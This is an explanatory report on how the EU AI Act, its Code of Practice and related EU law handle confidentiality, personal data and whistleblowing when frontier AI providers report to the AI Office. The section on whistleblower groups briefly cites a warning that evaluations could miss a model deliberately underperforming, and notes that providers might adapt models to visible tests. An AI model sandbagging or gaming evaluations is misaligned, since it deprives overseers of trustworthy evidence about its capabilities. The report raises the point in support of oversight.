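# Confidentiality, data protection and whistleblower protection under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules

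## What providers must tell the AI Office, and which other laws apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which many such systems run, and it puts the heaviest duties on the companies ("providers" in the Act) behind the most capable models. These providers must look for ways their models could cause large-scale harm, reduce the risk, and account for their work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office's decisions are legally the Commission's.

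To account for their work to the AI Office, providers must hand over material they would normally keep confidential, such as test results, security arrangements and plans for the next model. Some of that material contains personal data. Some of what the AI Office most needs to know may come from employees whose employer would prefer them to stay quiet. EU law on trade secrets, data protection and whistleblowing therefore applies alongside the AI Act.

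### Which models, and which duties

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The AI Office's working test, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, is whether a model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model counts as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

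The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's definition of "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to those frontier capabilities and able to spread at scale from the model to the products and people that depend on it. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

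*Article 55* adds four duties for these models, beyond those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and document that testing. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also adequately protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

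### The voluntary Code beside the binding Act

Article 55 doesn't specify what a risk assessment should contain or when to send it, but the Code of Practice of July 2025 does. Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission in three chapters, and only the Safety and Security Chapter ("the Chapter") deals with systemic risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text with a statement by the Chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, including Zacherl. They assumed when drafting that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

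The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Signing the Code gives a provider limited legal protection. The Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July 2026, states that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. To gain that presumption, a provider must follow either a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications that the Commission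 adopts. A signatory does get a recognised way to argue that it complies and, according to the Commission, less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The Omnibus also took away the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act, leaving a published assessment of whether the code is adequate. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, which might have left signatories with nothing to rely on. Recital 41 of the Omnibus deals with this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where the drafters evidently meant Article 55(2).)

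A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under *Article 55*. Paragraph 2 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It need not send a Model Report, but it would probably have to disclose much the same facts to persuade the Commission. Paragraph 3 applies the Act's confidentiality rule to everything the AI Office obtains under the article, including trade secrets, whether or not the provider signed.

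### How information reaches the AI Office

Signatories send two main documents. One is the Framework, which describes how a company assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk across all its models. It sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and the company's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework and every update within five business days of approving it internally.

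The Model Report covers one model, or several closely related ones, and is the more revealing document. It contains:

- the model's architecture and training method in outline, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
- the company's detailed reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would fail;
- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
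- the safety and security measures in place and the limitations of the safety measures;
- a high-level account of how the company means to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ.

The report must also cover anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, for example a new architecture that makes training much cheaper, which may be the company's most valuable secret. The company sends the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, and may redact only what national security law requires it to. It may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report first. A signatory updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

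Companies have less time to report serious incidents, and the deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. A company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm. The first report identifies the victim or affected group. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, also includes an analysis of the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. In incident reports, unlike in the Model Report, signatories redact whatever other EU law requires them to.

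Article 91 of the Act also lets the Commission, through the AI Office, request documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. Signatories undertake to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, so that they can provide it on request.

The Commission can demand access to the model itself as well as documents. Article 92 gives it the power to evaluate models, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access it may require. This may extend to source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the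 evaluators did. Outside experts who carry out an evaluation for the Commission must accept the Act's confidentiality rule.

People who work with a provider can also report possible violations through the AI Office's online Whistleblower Tool, which the provider does not control. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use a separate channel if they suspect the model's provider of breaking the rules.

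### Trade secrets, personal data and whistleblowers

Under Directive (EU) 2016/943, a trade secret is information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The Directive gives the holder remedies against anyone who unlawfully acquires, uses or discloses it. The Directive does not entitle a company to withhold information from a regulator, because it leaves in force the rules that require companies to give information to public authorities.

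Two similar EU regulations protect personal data. The GDPR (2016/679) governs companies and national authorities, while the EUDPR (2018/1725) governs the EU's own institutions. An incident report that names a victim therefore falls under the GDPR on the provider's servers and under the EUDPR once the Commission holds it. The Omnibus reworded the AI Act's data protection clause, Article 2(7), but the Act still does not affect either regulation, apart from two specific provisions on the use of personal data. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments to the GDPR itself were still under negotiation in August 2026.

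The Whistleblower Directive, (EU) 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of EU law they learned of through work. It forbids retaliation such as dismissal or demotion if the person had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true and used the Directive's reporting channels. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

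### The fourth recital and what a recital can do

The Chapter opens with ten recitals, which state principles before the commitments begin. The fourth, the "Principle of Integration with Existing Laws", sets out how the Chapter fits with the laws just described. Under this recital, the AI Office will handle whatever signatories send it under the Chapter according to Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. Anything a signatory tells the AI Office about future developments or future business activities is understood to be subject to change. Measure 8.3, on a healthy risk culture, touches on how companies treat staff who raise concerns, but it does not affect any duty under the Whistleblower Directive or the national laws that implement it. The recital adds that confidentiality obligations continue to apply "to the extent required by Union law", and that signatories may be able to rely on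 international standards where these cover the same matters.

These promises are worded a little oddly, as things that "the Signatories recognise", even though the AI Office is not a signatory. This hardly matters for confidentiality and whistleblowing, because Articles 55(3), 78 and 87 bind the parties anyway. The statement about future plans has no matching article in the Act, so the recital is its only basis.

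That is weak support. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals in legislation are not binding on their own, though courts and authorities read the articles in light of them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the provisions that follow it. The Chapter's recitals carry even less weight because they are the preface to a voluntary code. They can help to interpret a vaguely worded measure, but they cannot release a company from Article 55, the GDPR or the Whistleblower Directive.

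Measure 7.7 requires a Model Report without redactions, with national security law as the only exception. A signatory therefore could not rely on the recital's phrase about preserving confidentiality to black out commercially sensitive pages. In another of the Chapter's recitals, signatories accept that every commitment should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours disclosure to the AI Office in doubtful cases.

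### When the rules took effect

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow later |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 and the confidentiality rule in Article 78 start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models; the Whistleblower Directive starts to cover breaches of the AI Act |
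| 10 August 2026 | The Implementing Regulation on evaluations and fining procedure enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | The rules become enforceable for models already on the market before August 2025 |

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113(b), which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives in its amended form, names Article 78 separately and sets that date. Some websites wrongly give 2 August 2026, which is the Act's general date of application and the date when most of the chapter containing Article 78 began to apply.

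During that year, providers had duties and the AI Office had to keep their information confidential, but the Office could not yet enforce the duties. The Whistleblower Tool opened during this period, but eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* records the Commission's warning that the Directive would not automatically protect insiders from retaliation for reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026.

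The Omnibus did not change the 2024 rules on confidentiality (Article 78) or whistleblowing (Article 87). It heavily amended Article 75 and added Articles 75a to 75d, which give the AI Office powers of inspection and sanction over certain AI systems, mainly those that run on a model from the same company or corporate group. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own frontier model now generally answers to the AI Office for the chatbot under Articles 75 to 75d and for the model under Chapter V.

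## Three views on how much secrecy supervision needs

The AI Office depends on the companies it supervises for most of what it knows about their models. Providers and their trade associations conclude that the Office should guard this information closely, and often that it should collect less. The legal scholars Thomas Margoni and Leona King would make companies prove each claim to secrecy and have a public authority decide whether to accept it. The chairs who led the Chapter's drafting put more weight on employees being able to safely tell the Office what a company's documents leave out. So do the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

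### Providers: secrecy as the price of candour

The law can force a company to hand over a Model Report, but it can't easily force the employees who write it to be frank, or to run the test most likely to embarrass their employer. If they expect a competitor or a claimant's lawyer to read the report one day, they will write it with that reader in mind, and the AI Office will receive a report that is accurate but not very informative. A credible promise of secrecy removes much of their reason for caution.

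Providers seldom make this argument at such length. They came closest in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint response to the Code's second draft that does not name the companies behind it. They wrote that external assessors should not be able to publish their results because this "could disincentivize necessary cooperation". The remark concerns outside testers rather than the AI Office, but the mechanism is the same. The companies offered no evidence that publicity had made anyone less cooperative. Such evidence would be hard to find, because outsiders cannot tell how many doubts a company's staff chose not to write down.

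They wrote much more about the harm leaks would do. One worry is competition, and the joint paper lists model parameters, departures from standard architecture and details of each training stage as trade secrets. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry response, repeats the objection to describing unusual architecture and proposes that companies report only how their design choices affect the model's behaviour or capabilities. Boniface de Champris of the technology trade association CCIA told Euronews (2025) that the third draft's copyright and transparency duties "would threaten trade secrets".

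The other worry is security. The joint paper objects to disclosing where companies have data centres and store model weights, since attackers could use the information. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* adds "information hazards", meaning facts that could help a reader do harm. An example would be a precise account of which safeguard stopped a model from assisting with a pathogen, and how nearly it failed.

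Trade associations developed the security argument in April 2026, when the Commission consulted on the draft Implementing Regulation. BSA (2026), a software industry body whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected most strongly to third-party access to model weights. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model for another purpose, and BSA cited a 2024 RAND report that listed 38 ways to attack model weights. It also feared that an EU demand for weights would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law. It added that source code could end up with competitors.

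CCIA Europe (2026) focused on how the Commission's own procedures might expose secrets. A company facing a fine could see the documents cited in the Commission's preliminary findings, and CCIA Europe feared that source code and trade secrets would reach third parties this way. Under the draft, the Commission could disclose material that a company had claimed as confidential unless the company objected within a week. The same outside expert could also evaluate several competing providers and accidentally reveal what one of them was doing. The draft required the Commission only to "take into account" whether an expert had security protocols. CCIA Europe wanted to make those protocols compulsory and have experts delete the material they held when their contracts ended.

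Security is the providers' stronger argument, because a company cannot recall stolen weights. But it did not persuade the Commission, which kept its access powers in the final regulation.

One weakness of the candour argument is that providers often ask, in their own submissions, to tell the regulator less. The joint paper, for example, suggests replacing a description of all tests and their results with "a general statement explaining any testing". If fear of disclosure were the main obstacle to candour, one would expect companies to offer the full results under strict confidentiality. They could fairly reply that they had no experience yet of how well the AI Office keeps secrets, and that withholding information is the only protection that requires no trust in the recipient. But that is an argument for limiting disclosure, and the Office would learn less as a result.

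### Margoni and King: prove the secret and let an authority decide

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, start from the Trade Secrets Directive and describe trade secrecy as a conditional entitlement. The protection does not apply where EU law requires or allows disclosure, or where someone discloses information to protect a legitimate interest, as a whistleblower may. Article 78 of the AI Act includes the same conditions because it refers to the exceptions in Article 5 of the Directive.

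They derive a two-step test from this. A company may withhold information only if it meets the Directive's definition of a trade secret. Even then, the company must disclose whatever the Act itself requires. Their main example is Article 53, under which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. On their reading, Article 78 stops authorities from passing on what they receive, but it doesn't release the company from its duty to disclose.

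Margoni and King expect many claims to fail at the first step. Courts in several member states have rejected assertions that "all company information" is secret, because a claimant has to identify the secret precisely. A training set scraped from the public web usually doesn't qualify, because it is too diffuse and too easy for others to collect. The company's rules for selecting the data might qualify, and so might a private collection of annotated medical images. Margoni and King would also read the Act's looser phrase "confidential business information" as covering only trade secrets.

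On this view, an authority or a court should apply the test, rather than the company. The argument draws on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, including *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, on data protection, and *Antea Polska* (2022), on public procurement. In *Antea Polska* the Court held that a public buyer may not simply accept a bidder's claim that information is secret, but must require the bidder to substantiate the claim and must assess it. If the claim holds, the buyer must still disclose the essential content in neutral form as far as possible.

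Under the AI Act, then, a company would have to show that disclosure would reveal a genuine secret and that secrecy is necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would give a reasoned decision, which the company could challenge in court. Even if its claim succeeded, the company would have to give the public a general account that people could understand. Margoni and King would also require a separate declaration for each secret and a public register of anonymised decisions, to discourage excessive claims. The starting point would be a "rebuttable presumption of transparency", because copyright holders and others need the summary to enforce their rights.

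Margoni and King's argument would have to be extended to cover Model Reports, because they exclude the Code from their scope and Article 55 requires no public summary. Part of the argument carries over easily, since Article 78 also governs the information the AI Office obtains under Article 55. If Article 78 binds only the recipient of information, a provider cannot cite it to withhold evaluation results from the Office.

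The presumption of transparency is harder to carry over because it rests on people's need for the training-data summary to exercise their rights, and Article 55 gives outsiders no comparable document. Companies would also win more often at the first step, because a training method, the weak points of a safeguard or a plan for the next six months is much closer to the bounded, valuable know-how that the Directive protects than scraped web pages are. The procedure can still carry over. When someone outside the AI Office seeks part of a Model Report, the company should have to justify each claimed secret, and an authority should rule on it.

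The lawyer Ian Gauci went further in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post on the Oxford Business Law Blog, arguing that trade secrets could defeat oversight. Regulators may ask only for what is "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define, while a company can often obstruct them merely by asserting confidentiality. Authorities would then have to litigate before they saw the evidence. Gauci also complained that the Act doesn't distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it to a regulator that must keep it secret. Gauci proposed giving companies 30 days to substantiate a confidentiality claim. If a company failed, the material would go automatically to the authority in a secure environment.

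This picture fits systemic-risk models less well than the AI systems and national authorities that Gauci mostly had in mind, because signatories may not redact trade secrets from Model Reports and the Commission has its own powers to demand material. Margoni and King also show that Article 53 already separates what goes to regulators, to other companies and to the public. But Gauci anticipated how companies would use the words "strictly necessary" in Article 78(2). In April 2026, CCIA Europe relied on that limit when it argued that the Commission should demand access to a model only as a last resort.

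### The chairs and the whistleblower groups: documents are not enough

In their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, the chairs and vice-chairs called the Chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also warned that legal gaps remained, for example in whistleblower protection.

The chairs recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI-related disclosures, allow anonymous communication through it, and publicise it. They said anyone who used it should have the same rights as someone who reports to a national authority, and mentioned deadlines for a response, the option of going public, and clarity about disclosing trade secrets. Clarity about trade secrets is important because almost anything worth reporting from inside an AI company could be one, and an engineer who can't tell whether a report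 would break the law may well not send it.

The statement doesn't explain why company reports fall short, but Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AI Whistleblower Initiative) do. They point out that insiders can detect problems that outsiders cannot readily observe. For the Model Report, for example, the company runs most of the tests and describes the results. The AI Office can look for inconsistencies and ask for more, but it has to know what to ask for. An employee may know that a team left out a bad result, or that the security arrangements on paper are not the ones in use. Koivula and Koch's own example is an employee who reports that a model has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55.

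As evidence that whistleblowing works, they cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has led to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. This shows that tips can produce real cases, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen in Europe, because the American programme pays informants a share of the money and the Whistleblower Directive provides no reward. An AI researcher may also be much less sure what counts as an inadequate risk assessment under a law this new than an accountant is about what counts as fraud.

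In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent testing organisation. METR warned that its tests could have missed deliberate underperformance by the model, and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that the Commission needs access to weights and infrastructure. The example also supports the case for insiders, who may know what the testers did not see.

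Uuk would also protect companies that build products on someone else's model and complain about the model's provider. Such a company may depend on the provider for its survival, and the provider could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. The draft regulation protected business secrets in detail but did not explicitly require a complainant's identity to be kept confidential.

### Where the views fit together

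These positions conflict less than the tone of the submissions suggests. Uuk wants the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations with legitimate trade secrets redacted. The chairs urge the AI Office to work more with other governments "while respecting trade secrets". Uuk also wants a complainant's identity to have the same protection as a business secret, which would do little to protect complainants if the Office couldn't keep secrets.

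The three views also partly agree on method. BSA suggests that evaluators work in a secure computing environment, Margoni and King propose something similar for sensitive annexes, and Gauci wants secure facilities at the regulators. The remaining disagreement is over custody. BSA would leave the model with the developer, while Gauci would have the authorities build and run the facilities.

CCIA Europe and Uuk both want stricter rules for the outside experts who carry out evaluations. CCIA Europe fears that experts will leak secrets to competitors, and wants providers to have a formal right to object to an appointment. Uuk would bar experts from working for providers for 12 months afterwards, out of concern that they will be lenient with a future employer. Uuk would still let people come straight from industry until August 2028 because so few others have the skills, though a provider might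 not want an evaluator who worked for its main competitor a month earlier.

A dispute over redactions may also have a solution. CCIA Europe objects to the Commission's broad discretion over whether sensitive material needs redacting. Margoni and King want an authority to make this kind of decision, but an independent one, and the Commission is awkwardly placed to judge a company's secrecy claims while preparing to fine that company. BSA asked for an independent procedural arbiter like the one in EU competition cases. If the arbiter's remit covered secrecy claims, it could satisfy both CCIA Europe and Margoni and King.

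Whistleblowing can support candour too. A company whose staff can safely report a misleading Model Report has more reason to write an honest one.

### Where they part

**Who may see the information.** CCIA Europe would limit access to the Commission's file to those who need to know. Uuk wants the public to learn what evaluations found and civil society groups to be able to submit evidence during proceedings. Margoni and King would settle each claim individually, which takes staff, and they warn that administrative capacity could become the bottleneck. The chairs thought the AI Office's safety unit needed 100 people.

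The parties also disagree about whether a company may log what the Commission's evaluators do. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft let the Commission have logging switched off where the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation required it. Uuk supported this because a provider that could see the tests might adapt the model to them. BSA replied that without logs a company cannot check that evaluators used its weights only for the stated purpose, and proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol. The Commission kept the power in the final regulation.

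The industry response to the third draft objected to a requirement to submit capability forecasts within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, which is often before training has finished. It warned that such forecasts would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". The final Chapter still requires companies to estimate when they will reach a higher risk tier, but it accepts time ranges and probability distributions.

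A company that had to stand by every estimate would make very cautious ones. But if it could revise them freely without explaining why, the AI Office would have little reason to rely on them. The problem looks worse because, according to the chairs' statement, nobody at the Office had the job of tracking developments at the frontier. The Office may therefore have few forecasts of its own to compare with the companies'. An insider could reveal that a company had submitted an estimate its managers did not believe.

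**Which workers the law protects.** Koivula and Koch write that EU law must govern the professional relationship, which leaves it unclear whether staff in the United States are protected. Several of the largest signatories do most of their development there. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether an employee can safely report a risk that comes only from a company's internal use of a model. Eucrim gives the response time for the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool as three months, or six in exceptional cases, which matches the times for national authorities. A prompt reply does not mean that the person who sent the report is protected against dismissal.

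Providers cite privacy as a reason to collect less personal data. The joint paper on the second draft asked the drafters to remove a reference to logging by companies that build on a model, partly because model developers often cannot see their business customers' data. But a supervisor investigating an incident may need to know who was harmed and what the user typed, and an insider's report will often name colleagues. CCIA Europe wants the Commission to protect what it receives to a standard based on the GDPR. The disagreement is over whether data protection law limits what may reach the AI Office, or mainly how companies and the Office must handle it.

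## How information is protected once the AI Office has it

A signatory can't black out its trade secrets before it sends a Model Report, so it has to trust the AI Office to keep them confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires this, and the EU Treaty separately binds EU officials to secrecy. Once the Commission opens a case that may end in a fine, the Implementing Regulation of July 2026 adds detailed rules on who may see which documents. These rules protect companies fairly well against leaks to competitors. They protect companies less well in disputes over what counts as a secret, because the Commission decides those itself, and when the information was sent before any case began.

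### What signatories hand over

In the text of the Code that Zacherl reproduces, Measure 1.4 allows no redactions to the Framework. The national security exception in Measure 7.7 applies only to the Model Report. It covers any national security law "to which Signatories are subject", so an American company could presumably rely on American law.

Companies will probably worry most about Measure 7.5, which covers changes to the wider risk landscape. Its examples include new architectures, techniques that make it easier to spread a training run over many sites, and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. A scaling law is a regular relationship between, say, a model's size and its performance. A company may spend a great deal to find one, but a competitor could use it after reading a single sentence. The AI Office wants this information to help estimate how soon other developers,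 including careless ones, could build an equally capable model.

The AI Office also receives this material early. Even when a company delays its full report, the interim report it sends first must include the Measure 7.5 information and the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable.

The Code is more lenient about reports by outside evaluators. Under Measure 7.4, a signatory has to include them only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so it need not breach an agreement with a testing firm.

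### Who has to keep the secret

Article 78(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, binds to confidentiality the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organisations that certify products) and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act. That phrase covers contractors, advisers and the independent experts on the scientific panel. All 60 experts signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

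All of them must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, subject to the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive. They must also protect inspections and investigations, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The security ground is important for frontier models because a flaw in a safeguard may not be a trade secret if several companies know about it, but a published description could still help an attacker. The investigations ground protects the AI Office's own work, such as a planned test, even from the company whose model it will test.

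Article 53(7) extends the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep, as Article 55(3) does for the systemic-risk duties. Article 78(1) covers all information that authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks, so it applies to a report that a company sends under a voluntary code, whether or not the report counts as information obtained under Article 55.

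Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also personally bars EU officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about businesses, even after they leave office. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), the EU's General Court held that information is covered if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. This test is broader than the definition of a trade secret. Even if a court adopted Margoni and King's view that "confidential business information" in the Act means only trade secrets, Article 339 could still stop an official from disclosing, for example, a damaging test result of no use to competitors.

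Recital 167 of the AI Act gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" as the reason for confidentiality. But Article 78 restricts only the disclosure of information, not its use, so the AI Office may read a frank admission in a Model Report and open a case against the company that made it. Under the Chapter's tenth recital, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but there is no equivalent recital for Model Reports. This weakens the argument that confidentiality encourages candour, because a company that fears the regulator more than it fears its competitors gains little from it.

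### Whether the necessity test covers models

Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk from "AI systems" and to exercise their powers under the Act and under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks.

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models, so a literal reader could conclude that the limit doesn't apply to questions about a model. A literal reader could also conclude that the AI Office must satisfy both halves of the sentence, but then the Office could hardly ever ask about a model alone, which would defeat the purpose of Article 91.

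The sentence is better read as listing two separate purposes. Requests about models fall under the exercise of powers, and the data must be strictly necessary for that. The Commission seems to agree, since Article 3(4) of the Implementing Regulation applies Article 78(2), with the necessary changes, to outside experts who evaluate models. Under the Code's Transparency Chapter, the AI Office will also request only the items of model documentation strictly necessary for its tasks.

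The limit applies to requests, so it has little effect on a Model Report, which signatories have committed to send. It would apply if the Office used Measure 7.3 to ask for more samples of a model's test answers than the report contained. A company that thinks a request goes too far has some chance of getting it annulled in court. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission request because its stated reasons were too vague.

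Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient. The article sets no such condition for evaluations to investigate systemic risks. CCIA Europe argued that access to the model should be a last resort, but strict necessity doesn't always make it one.

### Storage and deletion

Article 78(2) also requires "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, a standard the Act doesn't define. The Code is much more specific about what companies must do. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it defends against, including groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It must explain in its Model Report how its defences meet that goal.

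The Implementing Regulation has no comparable benchmark for the Commission. It requires companies to send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which shows who sent a document and whether anyone has altered it but doesn't hide the contents. If evaluators copied a model's weights to the Commission's servers, "adequate" protection would have to be about as good as the developer's own, because otherwise the weights would be easier to steal from the Commission than from the developer.

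Authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, which could take years. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, or from the day the infringement ends if it continues. An information request or another investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings can extend that limit. The Commission could therefore argue that it needs an old Model Report for a decade, and a company would struggle to prove otherwise. Much of the technical detail would be out of date by then, but a description of security arrangements might still be current.

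### Evaluators inside the company's systems

An evaluation under Article 92 can expose far more than a Model Report. The Commission must first adopt a decision that specifies the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. Under Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation, the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may allow evaluators to inspect and change the model's internal state while they interact with the model. The company can challenge the decision in the General Court.

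The Commission may use its power over logging only to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this power and BSA opposed it. When the Commission uses it, the company has no record of what the evaluators copied. The Regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log or to show one to the company afterwards.

To win damages from the EU after a leak, a company has to prove unlawful conduct, a loss and a causal link between them. Without a log of the evaluation, it may be unable to show that the leak came from the evaluation. The Commission could remove most of this difficulty by keeping a sealed log and opening it to the company once testing has finished.

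Article 3 sets the rules for outside experts. They must commit to confidentiality under Article 78 and comply with Article 339 of the Treaty, which would not otherwise bind people who are not EU staff. CCIA Europe had asked for compulsory security protocols and for data deletion at the end of a contract, and the final text largely provides both. The Commission need only "take into account and assess" experts' protocols before appointing them, but experts must maintain appropriate protocols throughout the appointment. The deletion rule in Article 78(2) also applies. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets.

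Companies may submit reasoned observations that an expert chosen to evaluate them lacks the required qualities, but they cannot veto the choice. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert lacks those qualities. (The dismissal clause refers to observations under paragraph 4, but the right to submit them is in paragraph 5.) When it judges independence, the Commission considers an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Regulation does not restrict where the expert works next, so someone who has studied one company's weights could join a competitor soon afterwards. The duty of secrecy would continue, but it is hard to enforce when the information is in a person's memory.

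### Who sees the file when the Commission prepares a fine

A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence. Secrecy and fairness conflict most directly here, because giving it access could reveal the secrets of other companies whose documents are in the Commission's file.

Such documents could easily be there. The Chapter often requires measures that are at least "state of the art". One way to show that a company fell short is to compare its measures with what its competitors achieved, and a competitor's Model Report would be the obvious evidence for that.

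Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported that the Commission's procedures would draw on precedents. The system in Article 8 closely resembles the one the Commission uses under the Digital Markets Act, its law on large online platforms. Access begins only after the Commission has sent the company its preliminary findings, and it comes in two forms:

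- The company itself receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets redacted.
- A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the whole file without redactions. They may not share the contents with their client or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings.

The outside advisers cannot be employees of the accused company. If an adviser joins that company or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, the adviser and the accused company must both tell the Commission, and the adviser must confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. This is stricter than the rule for the Commission's own evaluators, even though an evaluator may have seen more.

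The Commission may require advisers to read some documents only at its premises. In exceptional cases, it may withhold or redact a document even from them, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to the defence. It may also provide redacted copies instead of full access to avoid a disproportionate delay. Access does not extend to the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, though the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

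Under this arrangement, the accused company's lawyers may find a document that helps the defence but be unable to discuss it with the engineers who would understand it. They have one week after gaining access to ask for a version they can show their client, and the Commission agrees only if this is indispensable for the defence. The time for answering preliminary findings is also short. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted that the March draft gave companies at least 14 days to respond in no more than 50 pages. The final text allows at least 21 days and keeps the page limit.

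### How a company can lose a claim to secrecy

Under Article 9, the Commission may ask whoever supplied a document to identify the secrets in it. It may then set a deadline for the supplier to justify each claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the supplier does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

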